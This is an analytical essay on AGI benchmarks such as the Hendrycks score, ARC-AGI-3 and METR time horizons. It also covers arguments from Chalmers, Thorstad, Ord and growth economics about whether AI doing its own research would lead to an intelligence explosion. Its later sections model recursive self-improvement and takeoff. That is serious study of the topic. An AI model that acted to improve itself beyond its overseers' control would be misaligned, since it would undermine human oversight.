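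*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of checklist into a score. It defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. Its more than thirty authors include Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving many people a wide range of tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. They treated each group as a sign of an underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their ten abilities 10 points, divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning, and 1 for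 working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

They specify tasks and give examples but don't fix a set of questions. Graders can use the best tests available at the time, so a developer can't get a high score just by training on the answers. But two graders may give the same system different scores.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
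| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a companion article in AI Frontiers, describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. GPT-5's total score was 30 points higher than that of GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, but it scored no better on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. These three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. If the total kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100 in early 2029, but that assumes these three abilities would start to improve.

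Both models scored zero for memory storage because neither could keep what it learned from one session to the next. The tasks are ordinary, such as recalling a grocery list or using a balance sheet format that a colleague explained earlier in the week. For retrieval, both models recalled many facts quickly but often made facts up, so both got 0 of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations. The speed scores seem less important. Both models read, wrote and calculated quickly and lost points mainly on tasks with images, sound or a mouse, which look more like engineering problems.

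Developers often work around these weaknesses. They paste a whole codebase into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, or connect it to a search engine so it can look up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. A long context takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and in their view won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They seem right about very long tasks, but people also use notebooks and search engines, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A system should be judged by whether it can do the task and how much that costs.

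### Criticism of the score

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving every ability the same weight. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would get 9 points for speed, but it is hard to call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

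The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would partly fix the problem. Nine perfect scores and one zero would then give 0 instead of 90%, and nine perfect scores and one score of 10% would give 79%. But this overcorrects, because GPT-5 has at least one zero and would score 0 overall, the same as a system that could do nothing.

A deeper problem is that the theory describes people. A person who can do calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, so an examiner can learn a lot about someone's other skills by testing a few. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that is very rare in healthy adults. For AI, the test items may therefore be much weaker evidence about untested skills. For the same reason, the weights within each ability look arbitrary. Planning is worth one point, the same as keeping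 a musical beat, although planning matters far more to most intellectual work.

The standard is also higher than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every dimension tested, which few graduates have. So GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it has 57% of an ordinary adult's ability, and nobody knows what a typical adult would score.

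The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models would probably do better on reasoning and vision, but full marks for reasoning would add just three points to GPT-5's total. We have to use separate tests to see what has changed since GPT-5.

### Hard mathematics and unfamiliar games

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% when Epoch released the set in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of a corrected version with 43 problems. Few if any mathematicians could do that across so many branches of the subject. But the problems are fully stated, so the benchmark doesn't test the ability to choose which problem to work on, which is much of a mathematician's job.

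The ARC-AGI-3 test requires almost no knowledge. A system plays turn-based games on a grid without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on whether the system finishes and how many actions it uses. ARC Prize calibrated the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The best AI systems scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

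GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% that September, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Under it, a model carries only the notes it chose to write from one request to the next, and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the older parts of a conversation that gets too long.

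| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with it set to maximum. Most of Astra's errors in the Standard harness therefore seem to come from losing track of its own work rather than from failing to understand the games. The odd result at the bottom of the middle column fits this explanation. A model with no hidden reasoning may put more of its working into the notes, where it survives, though ARC Prize doesn't say why the score goes up.

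The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much Sol gained from retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Strands Agents, a vendor of software for building AI agents, claims that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

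ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human players could remember their earlier moves. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it solved a game.

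Astra's notes contain shorthand such as "extend8 to3", meaning a change to one of the coloured mechanisms on the board. Astra had worked out the rules and written itself a compact model of the game. But the games are deterministic, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize calls the result a step change in capability but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the real world is much more complicated and open-ended.

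### Long tasks and the physical world

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then fits a curve to the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's estimate of h was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, three and a half hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, it was at least 16 hours. (A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth.)

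A system with a horizon of 16 hours can't be relied on to finish two days of work. If β is 1, for example, it succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. An employer who needs 99% reliability would find it much less useful than they might expect from the 16-hour figure. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody has measured in this way whether a system can do a month-long project. Those tasks are neater than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a program can usually score.

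Until recently, AI models were clearly weak at using ordinary software. In 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use in programs such as spreadsheets and web browsers, compared with 72% for people. OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The company now calls Astra the world's best computer-use model, though that is its judgement of its own product.

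Among physical tasks, AI has done best at driving. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its taxis with human driving on similar roads and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The comparison comes from the company and covers only the areas where it chooses to operate. It is good evidence that a machine can drive more safely than a person in those areas, but it doesn't address LeCun's complaint that machines can't drive everywhere after 20 hours of practice.

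General-purpose robots are much further behind. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. Its robotics chapter argues that a system can't learn to act just by reading text or watching video. According to the chapter, though, there is no intrinsic obstacle, and researchers may already have most of the building blocks.

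### Karpathy's missing pieces

Nick Bostrom has remarked that a current system is always on its first day at the job. A good employee improves for years, and none of these tests measures that difference. A METR study of its own software repositories suggests how much that experience matters. Outside contractors who were competent programmers but didn't know the project took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code.

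Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, compares what a model's weights retain from training to a hazy recollection of something you read a year ago. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he says text in the context window is more like working memory. Patel calculates that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights stores about 0.07 bits in those weights for each of the 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, it was trained on. In the context window, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, or 35 million times as much.

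The ratio exaggerates the difference in what the model learns. A token is one of about 128,000 possibilities, so it carries at most 17 bits, and most of the 320 kilobytes consists of intermediate results the model computed from it. But the ratio helps explain why a model answers questions about a chapter far better when the chapter is in its prompt.

Karpathy suggests that people build up something like a context window during the day, and that sleep distils part of it into the brain's connections. Language models have no such stage. When a session ends, the context window is cleared, and the next session starts from the same weights.

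A model could keep learning if it were trained while in use, but new training tends to overwrite old. Take a network with one weight, y = wx, that has learned to output 6 when x is 2, so w = 3. If it then trains only on a new example, in which x is 1 and the answer is 5, w moves to 5 and the network outputs 10 when x is 2. A large network has enough weights to fit both examples, but training on the new one alone does nothing to preserve the old answer. Developers can mix old examples in with the new, but this takes considerable extra computation.

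Karpathy and Hendrycks et al. both mention an option that needs fewer resources, the low-rank adapter. The original weights W stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A company could store one adapter for each customer or job. The technique already exists, but AI still lacks a dependable way to decide what to put into an adapter without human engineers choosing the data.

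Karpathy also thinks that models learn inefficiently from trial and error. To train a model on a mathematics problem by reinforcement learning, developers let it make perhaps a hundred attempts, check the final answers, and make every step of the successful attempts more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it found the answer. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because minutes of work produce a single verdict of right or wrong. A person would review the solution to work out which parts had helped.

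His description is accurate, but the method works better than it sounds. Useless steps also turn up in failed attempts, so the errors partly cancel over many attempts. The method needs a huge number of attempts, which is practical for developers in mathematics and programming but not in running a business, where one attempt takes ten years.

He also thinks models rely too much on memorized knowledge, and might reason better if developers could remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving skill. For example, when he wrote nanochat, a small chatbot program of about 8,000 lines, the coding models kept trying to replace his own method for coordinating eight chips with the standard one. Another problem is that some parts of the brain have no counterpart in a language model. He can't say what would correspond to the hippocampus, which is important for forming new memories.

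Karpathy considers all these problems solvable but difficult. He said in 2025 that models could not use computers properly and were poor at writing code nobody had written before. At least the criticism about computer use is much weaker now, while his point about continual learning has held up better.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun's criticism is more radical. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models).

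He argues that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going irrecoverably wrong at each token, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001 and n is 10,000, that probability is about 0.005%. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the model can't recover has turned out to be wrong. Current models often notice a mistake, go back and try something else, and they reach correct answers after far more than 10,000 tokens.

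He also argues that text is too poor a source to learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at roughly 2 megabytes per second the optic nerve has delivered around 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models, and it describes the physical world directly. The argument helps explain why robots lag so far behind chatbots, but it is weaker when applied to intelligence in general, since people blind from birth learn to reason well without visual data.

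What he wants to build instead is a world model, a system that predicts the consequences of actions. Predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful, because most details, such as the movement of leaves, are unpredictable and don't matter. His design uses an encoder E to turn each scene x into a short summary. A predictor P takes the summary and an action a, and training reduces the error in its guess about the summary of the next scene x′:

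‖P(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖²

An encoder could bring the error to zero by giving every scene the same summary, but it would learn nothing about the scenes, so the training method has to prevent that. Once the model works, a robot can plan by simulating sequences of actions with it and choosing the one that ends closest to the goal.

Meta tested the approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of video and then on just 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it controlled a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects, succeeding 65 to 80% of the time. That is encouraging given how little robot data it used, but tidying a kitchen is much harder than moving objects around a table.

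Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the broadest version of LeCun's view. Astra descends from the language models he criticises, yet it built usable models of unfamiliar worlds by interacting with them. He can still reply that a grid with exact rules is easy to describe in symbols, unlike a wet plate sliding off a pile.

### Does scaling suffice?

People who think scale, reinforcement learning and engineering are enough can point to many tests that were supposed to require something new. In the early 2010s, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a set of puzzles like the one about the horse's head and the barn's roof as an alternative to the Turing test, arguing that solving them takes common sense. By 2019, language models got about 90% right. François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 so that memorised patterns would be little help. GPT-4o scored about 5% on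 it in 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% that December, and the best models of 2026 reach about 98%.

They can also argue that continual learning will emerge in the same way. Nobody programmed language models to learn from examples in the context window. They acquired the ability because it helped them predict text. Patel puts a similar argument to Karpathy, that a model trained over many linked sessions and rewarded for using what it learned in earlier ones might learn to keep good notes or even to adjust its own weights. Karpathy is doubtful, because each session still begins from scratch. But a model that begins by reading its own notes isn't quite starting from scratch. How far this can go depends on how much of a job people can write down, which is probably a lot for an accountant's assistant and much less for a surgeon.

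In the survey AAAI ran for its 2025 report, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, according to TechSpot. The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them mainly affiliated with universities and 19% with corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robotics, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. University researchers also have less access to the largest models, and perhaps more reason to hope that ideas matter more than budgets.

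The question's wording also affects what the answers mean. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, but "scaling up" suggests using the same methods at a larger scale, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect a modest improvement in method to be enough. The accompanying report, as The Decoder summarises it, lists long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world as weaknesses. Planning has improved a great deal since then, at least in games and software. The respondents may also have underestimated how well learned networks could reason. Of those who answered that part, 62% thought that symbolic methods would have to supply at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning, but the models that have since done so well at mathematics are still mainly learned networks.

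Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new idea. OpenAI raised its score on the first ARC test from 5% to 76% by training models to reason at length before answering. It seems fair for believers in scale to call this more computing applied to an old technique, and for sceptics to say that simply making GPT-4o larger would not have achieved it.

In a small experiment, Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. With methods developed over the next 33 years, he halved its error rate using the same data. To reduce it further, he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. If that is typical, new ideas and scale have each contributed a large part of AI's progress.

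The persistent gaps are the best evidence for the sceptics. GPT-5 was a far stronger model than GPT-4, but both scored zero for memory storage. More computing did not narrow that gap, as we should expect if the weights never change after training. The score for hallucinations did not change either, but this is weaker evidence because the scheme awards only whole points, so a model that invented facts half as often could get the same score.

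Learning on the job probably requires some change in method, though it may be as small as a reliable routine for updating an adapter overnight. Physical skill may require a larger change. But claims that current methods had reached their limit in reasoning, mathematics and learning new games have repeatedly proved wrong, and a sceptic who makes such a claim again should name in advance a test they expect those methods to fail.

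For continual learning, an employer could run such a test now. The employer would give a system one job for six months, letting it keep any notes but never retraining it, and then compare its work with that of a fresh copy given the same notes. If neither is much better than the system was on its first day, notes are not enough. If both are as good as an employee with six months' experience in the job, that job did not require the missing idea.

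## What does a singularity require beyond human-level AI?

Even if developers close all of these gaps and build human-level AI, an intelligence explosion may not follow. Good thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" cause one, but the ability to design a better machine doesn't guarantee that the improvement will be large or that the next one will come sooner. His inference needs further assumptions about how much each improvement helps with the next and how long each round takes.

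### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
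2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is much more cautious than Vinge's or Kurzweil's forecasts. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

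Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to copy it closely enough to reproduce what it does. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he gave the evolutionary argument less weight, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They point out that intelligence may have evolved on hardly any planets, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one of them, so our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

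The second premise requires people to build the first human-level AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't an extendible method. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is more like the original person, not more intelligent. Emulations on fast hardware might still help people find an extendible method. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people have nearly always been able to improve such methods.

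The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument needs only a small extension, from human level to a little above it, and that more intelligent systems could then look for new methods themselves. This seems right, but even a small extension isn't automatic. A language model that only imitates human writing might stop near the level of the writers. Developers now add training by trial and error, which has no obvious ceiling in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is less clear how they would train a model to have better judgement than any person.

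The third premise draws on Good's own reasoning. Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 on some scale and can build a machine that scores 110. If a designer who is 10% more intelligent can build machines that are 10% more intelligent, this machine can build one that scores 121, which can build one that scores 133, and so on. The 49th machine scores over a hundred times the human level. This assumes the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the score never gets more than about 21% above the human level.

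Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. His evidence is that fairly small differences in design ability between people lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing comparable.

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two criticisms of the Turing example. First, it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Second, it concerns design ability, not intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but unable to do what he did. Both criticisms seem correct, so Turing is not much evidence for the proportionality thesis, though the thesis could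 still be true.

A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody that makes the same weakness easier to see. In it, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits what teaching can achieve. Chalmers replies that designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects. Designers can change the machine itself, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have. This answers the objection about capacity, but it doesn't show that a better designer would produce a proportionately better one.

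Chalmers thinks the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, so he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it. He has no conclusive argument for the thesis.

The argument works with any ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, such as programming, so it doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. If that ability is programming, though, an explosion matters only if other abilities improve with it. Better programmers may well solve more scientific problems, but it is much less obvious that they would be better at preventing wars. Chalmers also notes that the process could in principle start below human level, if a system with modest general abilities were good enough at improving itself.

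### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the rapid growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow. His first objection is that such growth is so unusual that people should give it a low probability until they have excellent evidence for it. In one model by Bostrom, Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

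A reader commenting on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, argues that accelerating growth has a long precedent. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, a pattern that would make the population infinite at a finite date if it continued. The world economy followed a similar pattern. But population growth stopped following it in the twentieth century. A 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, whereas in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This history makes a period of accelerating growth less extraordinary than Thorstad suggests, but it also shows that such a pattern can end within a few decades after lasting for a very long time.

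Thorstad also insists that the acceleration must be sustained. Commenters on his paper objected that a few days might be enough, because the important event is humans losing their place as the most intelligent agents on Earth. This dispute is partly about definitions. That loss would be momentous at any growth rate, but it would not count as an intelligence explosion without sustained acceleration.

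The second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs from each billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got fewer than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into the research. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the easy ideas would be gone no matter who was looking.

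Thorstad is probably right that ideas would get harder to find, but that doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. The commenter on *Summary* points out that AI research output can grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. In Thorstad's own example, Moore's law, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, which is only about 15% more for each doubling. If AI systems had been doing the research, and each doubling had let companies run twice as many of them, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than needed. But chip companies also needed factories and equipment, which more researchers would not have supplied.

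Those other inputs are his third objection, bottlenecks. If an algorithm has ten equally slow parts and programmers speed up nine of them, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. More generally, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the total speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the automated part takes up 90% of the original time (p = 0.9), making it a hundred times faster makes the whole only about nine times faster. Thorstad thinks mining, building factories and generating power are especially unlikely to become thousands of times faster overnight.

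One reply is that AI systems could work on the slow part too. If they halved the time it takes, the limit on the overall speed-up would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. Software research also needs no new factories, though it still requires experiments on existing chips. And even a tenfold speed-up would give the world a decade's worth of AI progress every year, as Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. But that would be a single speed-up. For AI progress to keep speeding itself up, AI systems would have to keep removing bottlenecks as fast as new ones appeared, and I know of no good argument that they could always do so.

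The fourth objection is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Everyone in this debate accepts that limits exist, but Chalmers sees little reason to think humans are close to the limit on intelligence, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it. He adds that speed alone would make a large difference, and imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

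This is a good argument that there is room above human level, but a particular process may reach other limits before those set by physics. Ord lists several. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for that chip. Training data may also lack information that nobody has recorded. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well above human level but far below the limits of intelligence.

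Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

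This result depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. Ord points out that the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithms of a player's strength. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Chalmers had already noticed that his argument can succeed on one measure and fail on the logarithm of that measure.

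Ord's point removes the evidence that progress is only linear, but it doesn't show that intelligence has been growing exponentially. To advance the argument, both sides need a measure whose scale isn't arbitrary. The number of human researchers that a given amount of AI could replace is a good candidate, and the commenter on *Summary* thinks the best arguments for an intelligence explosion use something like it.

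### One equation

We can put much of this dispute into a single equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the capability of AI, k sets the initial speed and r describes how the rate of progress responds to capability. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, the rate less than doubles. If r is more than 1, the rate more than doubles, and A goes to infinity at a finite date. The table starts from A = 1 with k = 1 per year, so capability initially grows at a rate of 100% a year.

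| r | A after 1 year | A after 10 years | Time until A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | 18 years |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite at 2 years | 1.8 years |

The last column matters for Chalmers's argument because he suggests a hundred times human intelligence as an example of what AI++ might require. With r = 0.5, each doubling of capability raises the rate of progress by only about 41%, which is less than his proportionality thesis requires, but A still reaches 100 in 18 years. So even if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, Chalmers could still be right that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within decades.

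This depends on k as well. With k = 0.1, everything takes ten times as long, so the 18 years become 180. It also depends on returns diminishing smoothly. Ord notes that diminishing returns can never completely stop growth in an equation of this kind, but this follows from the simple formula and may not be true of AI.

Bostrom's model has r = 2. It sets the rate of improvement equal to the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it, and assumes that effort grows in proportion to A. Constant difficulty would give r = 1, but Bostrom assumes that difficulty falls as 1/A, which makes the rate proportional to A². He based this on a supposition that systems had been doubling in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold and that intelligence didn't keep pace with hardware. Thorstad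 seems right that the history doesn't support falling difficulty. If difficulty rises with A, Bostrom's formula gives an r below 1.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam works through a case with strongly diminishing returns. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. It could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself (a factor of √2). The next improvement would be 19% and the one after that 9%, with the total gain approaching a doubling of the first AI's intelligence. Naam concludes there would be no takeoff.

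Naam's calculation is correct, but growth levels off because he assumes that every generation has the same amount of time and starts from scratch. If each AI instead builds on its predecessor's work, the same quadratic difficulty gives r = 0, which is steady linear growth with no ceiling, though still not an explosion. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that Naam also holds computing resources fixed, although a capable system could acquire more.

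Gwern also doubts that the difficulty of exact solutions matters much. Finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is very hard, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Likewise, an AI designer would need only a good design, not a perfect one. This is a fair reply to the argument that complexity theory implies slow improvement, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to design intelligence, and neither Gwern nor Naam has a measurement of r.

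### When AI does the research

Growth economists have a model that breaks r into parts. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed that technology improves according to

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The parameter λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because they duplicate one another's work and have to spend time coordinating. The parameter β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find, as in Thorstad's pond. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth rate by about 16% unless more researchers join.

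With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β. This is less than 1 whenever ideas are getting harder to find, so growth is slower than exponential. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially because the population has grown too.

AI changes the model because software can do the work of researchers. Let C be the amount of computing devoted to AI research and let A be how efficiently AI uses it. The supply of research labour is then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

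dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and growth is explosive if λ is greater than β. To see why, suppose AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With λ = 0.5, this raises the growth rate by 41%. With β = 0.25, harder ideas reduce it by 16%, so it rises by about 19% overall. It rises by another 19% with each further doubling, so each doubling comes faster than the last (r = 1.25). If β is 0.75 instead, the growth rate falls by 16% with each doubling, and there is no explosion (r = 0.75).

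Naam's favourite counterexample, Intel, fits this model well. Tens of thousands of people there use computers to design better processors, which go into the computers used to design the next ones. Naam observes that this loop didn't explode, and that the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. But people supplied most of the labour, and a faster chip didn't create more engineers. Intel is therefore good evidence that a feedback loop need not explode, but weaker evidence about a loop in which each improvement also enlarges the workforce.

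The model makes generous assumptions by treating all labour as AI labour and including no separate term for experiments. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of computing, a larger workforce will have to wait for computing time, and Thorstad's bottleneck returns. Researchers have only begun to estimate λ and β from data.

A measures efficiency here, not intelligence, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. The number of researchers at about human level would grow rapidly, but no individual system would have to become more intelligent. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that brought greater gains. Still, nobody has a comparably clear model of an explosion in intelligence itself.

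### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Suppose dA/dt = f(A) for some other function f. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

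A singularity occurs only if this total is finite. If f(A) = A^1.5 and A starts at 1, the total is exactly 2, which is the two years shown in the table. If f(A) = A, the total is infinite, so exponential growth never reaches a singularity.

Some functions lie in between. If f(A) = A log A, the total is also infinite, but A grows as a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every exponential. Kurzweil claims this kind of growth for computing. Ord gives a plausible example in which A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes a little more productive as their number grows, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Progress would then keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite.

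The range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. Ord's more important result follows from the way AI systems improve in steps. A laboratory has to design, train and test a model before the model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If it never changes, only finitely many rounds can happen before any date, and each adds only a finite amount of capability. Capability therefore stays finite at every date, even if each system is a million times better than the last.

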